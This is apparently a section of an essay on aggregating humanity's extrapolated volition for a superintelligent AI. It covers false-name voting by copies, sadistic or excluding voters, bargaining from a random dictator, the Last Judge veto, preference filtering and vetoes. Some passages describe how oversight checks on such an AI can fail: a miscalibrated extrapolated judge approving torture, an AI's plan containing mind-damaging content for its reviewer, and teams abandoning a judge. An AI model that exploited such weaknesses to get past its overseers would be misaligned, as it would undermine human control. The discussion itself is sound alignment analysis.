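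*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) gives a short argument for why numbers can't matter. The argument covers rules that don't use chance and voters who are never indifferent between two options. Suppose a voter named Ana casts a second ballot identical to her first.

1. Nobody may gain by repeating a vote, so the new result can't be better for Ana than the old one.
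2. Nobody may gain by staying away, so whoever holds the second ballot can't do better by withdrawing it. The new result therefore can't be worse.
3. Ana is never indifferent between two different results, so the result must be the same.

Adding a third identical ballot, or a billionth, doesn't change the result either. The rule can depend on which opinions exist but not on how many people hold them. If one voter wants a dark sky and another wants lights, a rule that treats both options alike and never picks at random cannot choose between them. Blueberry's formula also almost ignores the number of people who hold each opinion. Any rule that uses only the ballots and is completely safe from copying must ignore those numbers entirely.

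The result is less severe if extra votes cost something. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) presents a rule for two options that becomes almost certain to choose the majority's favorite as the number of voters grows. The rule does much worse if groups can share the cost of extra votes. The cost of an extra vote may help explain why one person, one vote works among humans, since parents who wanted one would have to raise a child for eighteen years. Compression brings that cost close to zero. Permits and deposits would raise it again, but a movement with many donors could still afford them.

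### An AI that can inspect minds

Conitzer's rules use only ballots, so they can't distinguish a million people who agree from one person voting a million times. An AI that could examine minds and computers could trace Dr. Evil's copies to a single scan and give them one vote in total, while giving a million unrelated people who happened to agree with him one vote each. It also wouldn't need people to take part, because it could extrapolate their volitions either way.

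Inspection would therefore solve the problem of false names if the AI could find out where each mind came from. Reading the minds might not be enough, because Dr. Evil could give every copy false memories of a different childhood, which the copy would sincerely believe. The AI would then need records of the hardware that had made the copies.

But each copy descended from Mira is a separate person, not a false name. An AI could know everything about the copies' ancestry, thoughts and motives without learning whether together they should have one vote or a million. Designers would have to tell it how much weight to give similarity and shared origins, or leave the decision to a base they had already chosen.

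One way to resist copying requires no inspection. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe earlier work on choices among separate items that voters judge independently. The designers can decide in advance that an item goes ahead if even one voter wants it, or only if everyone does. These rules treat doing something differently from leaving it undone, so they avoid the impossibility, and extra copies make no difference. For example, settling a star system could require everyone's consent, and any one member could be allowed to save a species from extinction. But one member can then decide for everybody, so Dr. Evil could block every settlement in the galaxy without making any copies.

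## What if some of those counted are sadistic, spiteful or want others excluded?

A base of all living humans would include torturers, people who think unbelievers deserve hell, and people who want their neighbors excluded. CEV is supposed to improve such wishes before combining them, but some might survive. Someone like Dr. Evil could do harm with a single vote if the aggregation rule gave hostile members enough bargaining power.

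### Cruelty, indifference and exclusion

Imagine three members of the base. Gus wants other people to suffer. Hana has no wish to hurt anyone, but she doesn't mind if her neighbor tortures digital minds on his own computer. Ivo wants the AI to stop counting people of another religion.

Gus's intended victims belong to the base, so their wishes count against his. The minds in the neighbor's computer have no votes, so a callous majority could ignore them, as Yudkowsky feared. Ivo wants to remove people from the base. If he succeeds, they can't object to anything the remaining members decide later. Yudkowsky also considers a variant in which a selfish 80% of humanity keeps the other 20% in the base but makes sure they grow up selfish too, so that nobody is left to complain.

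Idealization could help with all three. Ivo may believe lies about the other religion, and Gus may be ashamed of his cruelty, just as Fred is ashamed of his hatred. Hana is harder to change, because she may already know that the minds suffer, and learning more about their pain wouldn't necessarily make her care.

Some cruel wishes also come from people's ideals. In a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals an AI should have, points out that the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture recurs throughout history. He thinks people who sincerely try to do good can be very dangerous to others. If Gus admires stern judges, making him more like the person he wishes to be could make him more punitive. If he learned that God doesn't exist, he might stop wanting a hell, or he might decide that humans have to build one.

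Yudkowsky objects to designers extrapolating people's compassion while leaving out their hatred. He argues that the preference for compassion over hatred is itself a human judgment, and that CEV already includes it for anyone who wishes to be a better person. His argument doesn't cover people who have no such wish. He guesses that most people have it, but calls his reasoning on this point worthless because it rests only on intuition.

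### Bugs, burned money and eternal punishment

Experiments suggest that mild cruelty is fairly common. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), the psychologists Buckels, Jones and Paulhus asked about 70 students to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning toilets, or putting a hand in ice water. About a quarter chose to drop live bugs into what looked like a grinder, and another quarter chose to help. A hidden barrier saved the bugs. Students who scored high on a sadism questionnaire were the most likely to choose killing. In a second study, students could blast loud noise at an opponent who never retaliated. Some had to finish a tedious task first, and of the dark personality traits measured, only sadism predicted willingness to do it.

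Economists have tested whether people will destroy one another's money. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Zizzo and Oswald had small groups place bets and gave some players an undeserved bonus. Each player could then anonymously pay to destroy part of the others' winnings. Nearly two-thirds did so, and the richest players lost the most. In *The pleasure of being nasty* (2009), Abbink and Sadrieh removed the fear of retaliation by also destroying some money at random, so victims couldn't tell whether another player was responsible. Players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions.

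These results are a poor measure of how many people would, after reflection, want others to suffer. Someone who chooses to kill bugs may only want to avoid cleaning toilets, and a player who destroys another player's unearned bonus may be angry at the unfairness. The stakes were also tiny. Still, the money experiments give reason to worry about secrecy, because an AI that carried out a person's cruel wish would also protect that person from revenge.

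In a recent survey on punishment, with just over 1,000 participants after the researchers removed inattentive ones, about 10–14% of Americans and 16–19% of Chinese consistently endorsed extreme, eternal punishment. For example, they agreed that, if they could, they would build a system to make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. A quarter of the Chinese participants thought at least a tenth of people deserve such pain. Most people in China are not religious, so belief in God probably isn't the only source of these views.

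It is easy to agree with a sentence in a survey, and many participants might withdraw their answer if they saw the pain. But even if nine in ten changed their minds on reflection, more than 1% of people would still want a hell for somebody. Under one version of the parliamentary model, that could be enough to control the outcome.

### Bargaining in the shadow of a lottery

The parliamentary model protects minorities by making delegates negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote. In that lottery, 1% of the votes would give a 1% chance of winning, so a majority that ignores the minority's concerns risks losing everything. If negotiations failed, the expected result would be the same as making a randomly chosen member dictator.

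Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) explains how this rule rewards people who want to hurt others. He imagines a tiny group of fanatics who consider everyone else a heretic and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. They sincerely think this is right, so they are not bluffing, but they would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates fear the maximum punishment so much that they agree to vote for the lesser one.

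A reader who reviewed the post suggested a smaller example. Suppose four of five people would give everyone cake, which each person values at 1. The fifth, Gus, would spank the other four, which each of them values at −5. If they draw lots to decide who rules, each of the four has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2. Having no cake and no spanking is worth 0, so all four would rather let Gus eat the whole cake in return for leaving them alone than draw lots.

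The same calculation works for a planet. Let p be the share of members who would create a hell for everyone else, and let that hell be k times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future 0, the expected value for the others is (1 − p) − pk. With p = 1% and k = 100, that is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so they would accept almost any deal, even one that left them with nothing.

This assumes that all the others want the same heaven, that everyone judges a gamble by its average result, and that heaven and hell can be measured on a single scale. The table covers different values of p and k.

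| Share who would create hell | Hell as bad as heaven is good | 10 times as bad | 100 times as bad | 10,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.9989 | 0.99 | −0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.90 | −9 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.01 | −99 |
| 10% | 0.80 | −0.10 | −9.1 | −999 |

If hell is k times as bad as heaven is good, the others' expected value from drawing lots falls to zero when k = (1 − p)/p, which is 99 for a share p of 1% and 999 for a share of 0.1%. With a share of 1% and a k of 10,000, drawing lots is on average about 99 times as bad for them as heaven is good, so they would rather accept a certain punishment 98 times as bad.

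Cederborg thinks a clever AI could make k enormous. In his "lesser" punishment, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, all of which the heretic cares about as much as possible, and tortures those minds for 10¹⁵ years. The heretics would still accept this if the AI could devise something far worse.

That step is disputable, because people's concern may have a limit. Suppose nobody could regard any hell as more than 50 times as bad as heaven is good. If 1% of members were fanatics, the lottery would then be worth at least 0.49 to the others, where heaven is worth 1. They would still have reason to give up as much as half the value of the future to avoid the lottery, but they wouldn't accept torture to avoid it.

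The formula also gives only the worst deal the others would accept. The fanatics have a reason to bargain too, since without a deal they have just a 1% chance of getting their hell. Suppose they would value owning all the world's resources half as much as creating hell, and place no value on other people's heaven. Two percent of the resources would then be worth as much to them as the lottery. With k = 100, the others would give up everything if they had to, so the fanatics' share could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. A rule that chose the midpoint would give about half the resources to 1% of the people.

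In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that Cederborg's objection was more than enough reason not to start bargaining from a random dictator. He wrote that people who can't reliably spot such a problem, potentially including himself, aren't smart enough to build CEV reliably. He added that humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV anyway.

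Bostrom's original parliament of moral theories was much less exposed to this danger, because the theories that one person finds plausible seldom call for harming rival theories. A base of eight billion people almost certainly includes some who want to hurt others.

### Other places to start bargaining

Designers could drop the lottery and let the majority decide. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg considers a bloc of 51% whose members agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice to hurt the other 49%. Any rule that chooses an option whenever it beats every alternative in a two-way vote would let the bloc hurt them. In ordinary politics, a majority that cared so little wouldn't risk a civil war to hurt the minority, but an obedient superintelligence would remove that risk. Bargaining with a lottery as the fallback would restrain this majority,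 because the 49% would have nearly an even chance of ruling if no deal was reached.

Counting the strength of people's preferences would also protect the 49%, because they care much more about not being hurt than the majority cares about hurting them. The AI would then need a common scale for comparing different people's preferences. One proposal is to rescale each person's values so that everyone's vary by the same amount across the available options, and then add them up. Cederborg objects that this would give control to a man named Bob who values exactly one option and considers all others equally worthless.

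If the AI compares N options, Bob's values hardly vary across them, so rescaling his values to the standard amount of variation puts his favorite about √N above the rest. For someone whose values are spread evenly, the gap between best and worst is only about 3.5 after rescaling. Eight billion such people have a combined gap of about 28 billion, so Bob can outvote them all once N exceeds about 8 × 10²⁰. A superintelligence choosing how to arrange the world would have far more options than that. Few people resemble Bob, but one is enough to outvote everyone else, and a company could build a digital mind with values like his.

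Another idea is to keep the lottery but let delegates vote only for plans that make nobody worse off. This would rule out torture. But Cederborg thinks it would rule out everything else too, because among billions of people, any action by a powerful AI, including doing nothing, makes someone worse off. For example, if Gus hates to see other people happy, curing a disease makes him worse off.

Designers could instead have the AI do nothing if negotiations fail. Gus would then have no chance of creating hell, so he couldn't demand anything in return for giving it up. The others would expect 0 in the earlier example, or whatever life without the AI was worth. However, members who were content with the world as it is could demand large concessions before agreeing to any change, and if the project did nothing, a more reckless one might act instead.

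Dividing the universe's resources equally would give members a better fallback. If 1% were fanatics, the others would keep 99% of the resources, provided that the AI stopped everyone from attacking anyone else's share, so they would have little reason to make concessions to the fanatics. But Hana's neighbor could still create minds inside his own share and torture them, unless a further rule protected beings who owned nothing.

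Cederborg's own remedy is to restrict which wishes the AI takes into account. Under his modified parliament, a wish about a man named Steve counts only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The fanatics' wish to torture Steve would no longer count, so they couldn't use it to bargain. Everyone in the group would have the same protection.

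The rule depends on what makes a wish "about" Steve. Cederborg points out that a clever AI could hurt Steve by attacking whatever he cares about. If Steve loves a forest, a wish to burn it down might have to count as a wish about him, but so might a harmless plan to build a road there. "Well-being" is also ambiguous, since some persecutors sincerely believed that torture would save a heretic's soul. The rule protects only members of the base, so digital minds and animals outside the base would have no protection under it.

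Cederborg claims more broadly that any AI that does what a large group wants is bad for an ordinary member such as Steve, because Steve would have almost no influence over the AI's goals for him and a clever AI would find a way around obstacles to them. This is a good reason for Steve to want special protection, but it doesn't show that he should expect a bad result without it. That depends on what other people want for him and how the AI combines their wishes.

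### When nine-tenths of humanity is selfish

Removing the lottery doesn't protect anyone from a selfish supermajority, which the Arbital article calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that even after extrapolation, 90% of humanity would accept a world where people could own artificial minds as slaves, as long as they were among the owners, and that they would enjoy being god-emperors so much that the other 10% couldn't prevent this even by using all their bargaining power.

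In this case the builders' usual reasons for sharing control don't apply. Being fair to the 90% would be unfair to the slaves. The 90% hadn't supported the project, so the builders wouldn't be betraying supporters. The builders also couldn't defer to a wiser process, because by their own standards the result would be worse than what they would choose themselves.

The article proposes a check in three stages:

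1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive and works out their combined volition. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project and gives them an up-or-down vote on the result.
2. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's reasoning that would disregard other people if it held unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolated volitions then accept or reject this fallback.
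3. If they reject the fallback as well, the AI shuts down safely and the team thinks again or follows a plan agreed in advance.

Further instructions stop people from gaming the check. When the AI extrapolates everyone, it removes any worry about being checked, so people can't shape their wishes to get past the contributors. It also removes the contributors' hopes of getting something better from the fallback. They must judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

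The article defends the fallback by arguing that the people it partly excludes can't consistently object. If Gus demands that the AI include the part of him that would ignore everyone else, the builders can ask why they shouldn't ignore that part of him. This seems fair to Gus, but the test is vague. It isn't clear whether it would pass a kind dictator who looked after everybody without consulting them, since she would care about people's welfare but not their volitions. It also isn't clear who counts as "everyone else". If pigs count, the fallback might remove part of most people's reasoning. If only humans count, someone who respected every human but enslaved digital minds would still be included in full, even though those minds were the reason for the check.

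The check clearly returns some control to the people who build the AI. They can choose among three possible results, the same as the number of attempts Yudkowsky would allow at choosing a starting point. They have more power than that choice gives them, because they also write the test used in the fallback, and after a shutdown they may still have a powerful AI and be the only people able to restart it. If they tried again until they liked the result, they would be using their veto to choose the future. A binding limit on attempts would prevent that, but only if someone outside the team could enforce it.

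A veto over the result still gives much less control than counting only the designers' volition, at least if the builders have no other way to get what they want after a shutdown. But the contributors may share the majority's faults, in which case they would approve the slavery.

### The Last Judge

A simpler safeguard is to show the proposed future to one person, who can answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay calls this person the Last Judge and suggests choosing someone tolerant and broad-minded. He thought the programmers, too, should be free to stop the project until the AI was irrevocably running, but not to adjust the result.

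The judge's task would be very hard. Yudkowsky expected that something in any good future would horrify people today, so a judge might reject a future that later generations would love. He imagines a decision about infants that leaves their parents weeping but is supported by wise arguments. The judge would have to decide whether the parents' grief was a reason to shut down the AI. The Arbital article adds that an AI's model of the future might contain ideas that could damage or take over the mind of anyone who looked at it.

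The AI could also extrapolate the judge, so that the judge understood more. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023), also by Cederborg, gives several reasons not to rely on this. Suppose the designers try to extrapolate a judge named Steve, but their theory of what a human mind is is mistaken, and they get a very intelligent being that isn't really a version of him. The being knows it didn't come from a human, feels it has no right to overrule a human project, and approves a plan that would torture Steve. Steve himself doesn't object because he never saw the flaw in the plan.

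Designers might try to catch such errors by requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the method that produced it. But this test favors minds that approve simply because the method created them. It could also exclude the judges most able to help. If the AI used the same faulty method to extrapolate the judge and the rest of humanity, a judge who understood the fault would disapprove of the method and fail the test.

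People could also switch off a judge that works. A careful team might see its judge reject plan after plan, decide the judge must be broken, and launch the AI without it because a rival was about to launch something worse. Cederborg compares a judge to a seatbelt, which is useful unless wearing one leads the driver to think crashes are harmless.

An ordinary human judge avoids the problems of extrapolation but may not understand what the AI proposes. Either an ordinary or an extrapolated judge could stop an obviously hellish outcome if the AI described its plan honestly. Subtle injustices would be much easier to miss, particularly those done to beings the judge had never thought of as victims.

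### Leaving out some wishes

Philosophers and economists faced this problem long before anyone proposed CEV. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended a preference-based form of utilitarianism, argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice shouldn't count at all. In his view, we try to satisfy other people's preferences out of goodwill toward them, and goodwill toward Gus can't require anyone to help him hurt Steve. Gus would still count, except for the hostile part of his personality.

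Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) distinguishes personal preferences, about what people want for themselves, from external preferences, about what others should have. If white citizens want black citizens to receive less, counting that wish makes black citizens' share depend on how much others respect them. Dworkin's objection to counting external preferences also applies to kind ones. If people who don't swim support a new pool because they admire swimmers, the swimmers' wishes effectively count twice.

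Strictly excluding external preferences, as Dworkin proposed, would remove all indirect protection for beings outside the base, because members' concern for pigs, later generations and Agnes's grave is an external preference. Dworkin could rely on rights to protect people, but designers would have to write equivalent protections for everyone left out.

Robert Goodin discussed how to filter preferences in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). A society can block bad results after adding up what people want, as constitutional rights do, or remove some preferences before adding them up. He favored some use of the second method, and observed that people often filter their own preferences, for instance by keeping quiet in public about motives they would be ashamed to defend.

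CEV already includes something like a filter on desires. Yudkowsky would have the AI check whether Fred wants a particular desire included in his volition before it works out what that volition is. Each person would control their own filter, so it would remove a cruel impulse that its owner regrets, but Gus would keep his cruelty if he was proud of it.

If Gus's cruelty is to be removed against his will, someone else has to decide which desires to exclude. Harsanyi's filter would have to distinguish a man who hates his rich neighbor out of envy from a man who thinks justice requires sharing wealth more equally, though both want the neighbor to have less. Someone would also have to decide whether to exclude the desire to see murderers suffer. If the members decided by majority vote, Ivo's allies could classify another religion's rituals as antisocial. If the designers decided, they would impose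 their own moral opinions on everyone else.

That is why Yudkowsky refused to write a list of rights into the AI. When a reader objected that CEV put inalienable rights to a vote, he replied that an AI can find out about such rights only by consulting the people who believe in them. He asked whether the reader would want a small minority to impose a right that the reader didn't believe in. The reader answered that people should at least have power over themselves. Yudkowsky thought this would also settle a question for all of humanity in advance. But he also wrote that he would refuse to help people get some things even if everyone agreed on them, and that he thought CEV should refuse as well. The only way his proposal can guarantee that is the off switch.

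A filter that removes only the desire for another being's severe suffering as an end in itself would leave most political and religious disagreements alone. It would take away the fanatics' bargaining power and still let people care about animals or the dead. Designers would be imposing a moral opinion, though one that nearly all potential victims share. No such filter would affect Hana, however, because she has no cruel wish to remove.

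### Vetoes and thresholds

Designers could leave everyone's wishes as they are and require more agreement before the AI acts. If an action needs the support of 90% of the base, neither Gus nor the bloc of 51% can use the AI to hurt anyone. But just over a tenth of the members could also block something good. A minority that considered death natural, for example, could prevent the AI from curing aging.

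As with the unanimity rules for star systems, the result depends on what the AI does when members disagree. Suppose 90% of members would let people torture digital minds at home, and the other 10% want a ban. If the AI stays out of people's affairs by default, the ban fails and the torture continues. If the AI prevents torture by default and allowing it requires 95% support, the same 10% can keep it banned. Designers can therefore determine whether torture is allowed when they choose the default, even if they never mention torture.

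Yudkowsky's rule that blocking should take less agreement than steering applies especially to very distant future selves. If there is an 80% chance that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. This caution about steering works well against Gus, because creating his hell would take positive action. It gives less protection to the minds on the neighbor's computer, because the AI would have to interfere to save them.

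Giving every member a veto is the most extreme threshold. It would stop any plan to torture a member without that member's consent, but it would also stop nearly everything else. For example, Gus could refuse to let the AI cure anybody until the others paid him.

A narrower veto would cover only what the AI does to the person who holds it, much like Cederborg's rule. Steve could veto his own torture but not his neighbor's cure. The economist Amartya Sen described a problem with rules of this kind in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). A prude and a libertine have one copy of a scandalous book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each controls his own reading, the libertine will read the book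 and the prude won't, even though both would have preferred the prude to read it.

An AI that respected personal vetoes would sometimes produce results like this, which everyone involved would want to change. They could make a deal if the rules let people trade their vetoes. But that right is dangerous if someone can pressure Steve into trading away his protection against torture.

The table compares the rules in three cases. Except under the guaranteed floor, the AI does nothing unless the rule tells it to act.

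| Rule | 1% want everyone else tortured | 51% would mildly like to hurt the other 49% | 90% don't mind if people torture minds outside the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Blocked | Goes ahead | Torture continues |
| Bargaining from a random dictator | The 1% may win huge concessions | The 49% can bargain their way out | Depends on how much the 10% can offer |
| 90% support needed to act | Blocked | Blocked | Torture continues |
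| A veto for every member | Blocked | Blocked | Torture continues |
| A veto over what the AI does to oneself | Blocked | Blocked | Torture continues |
| A guaranteed floor against severe suffering | Blocked | Blocks the worst harm | Blocked, if the floor covers those minds and what people do to them |

The floor is the one proposed earlier for animals, extended so that the AI must also prevent people from causing severe suffering. It is the only rule in the table that reliably protects victims outside the base. It wouldn't stop Ivo, who could take away people's votes without hurting them. Designers could require every member's consent before the AI removed anyone from the base, so his targets could block their own removal. If that rule applied only to removals, members could still add chimpanzees, later generations or Mira's descendants.
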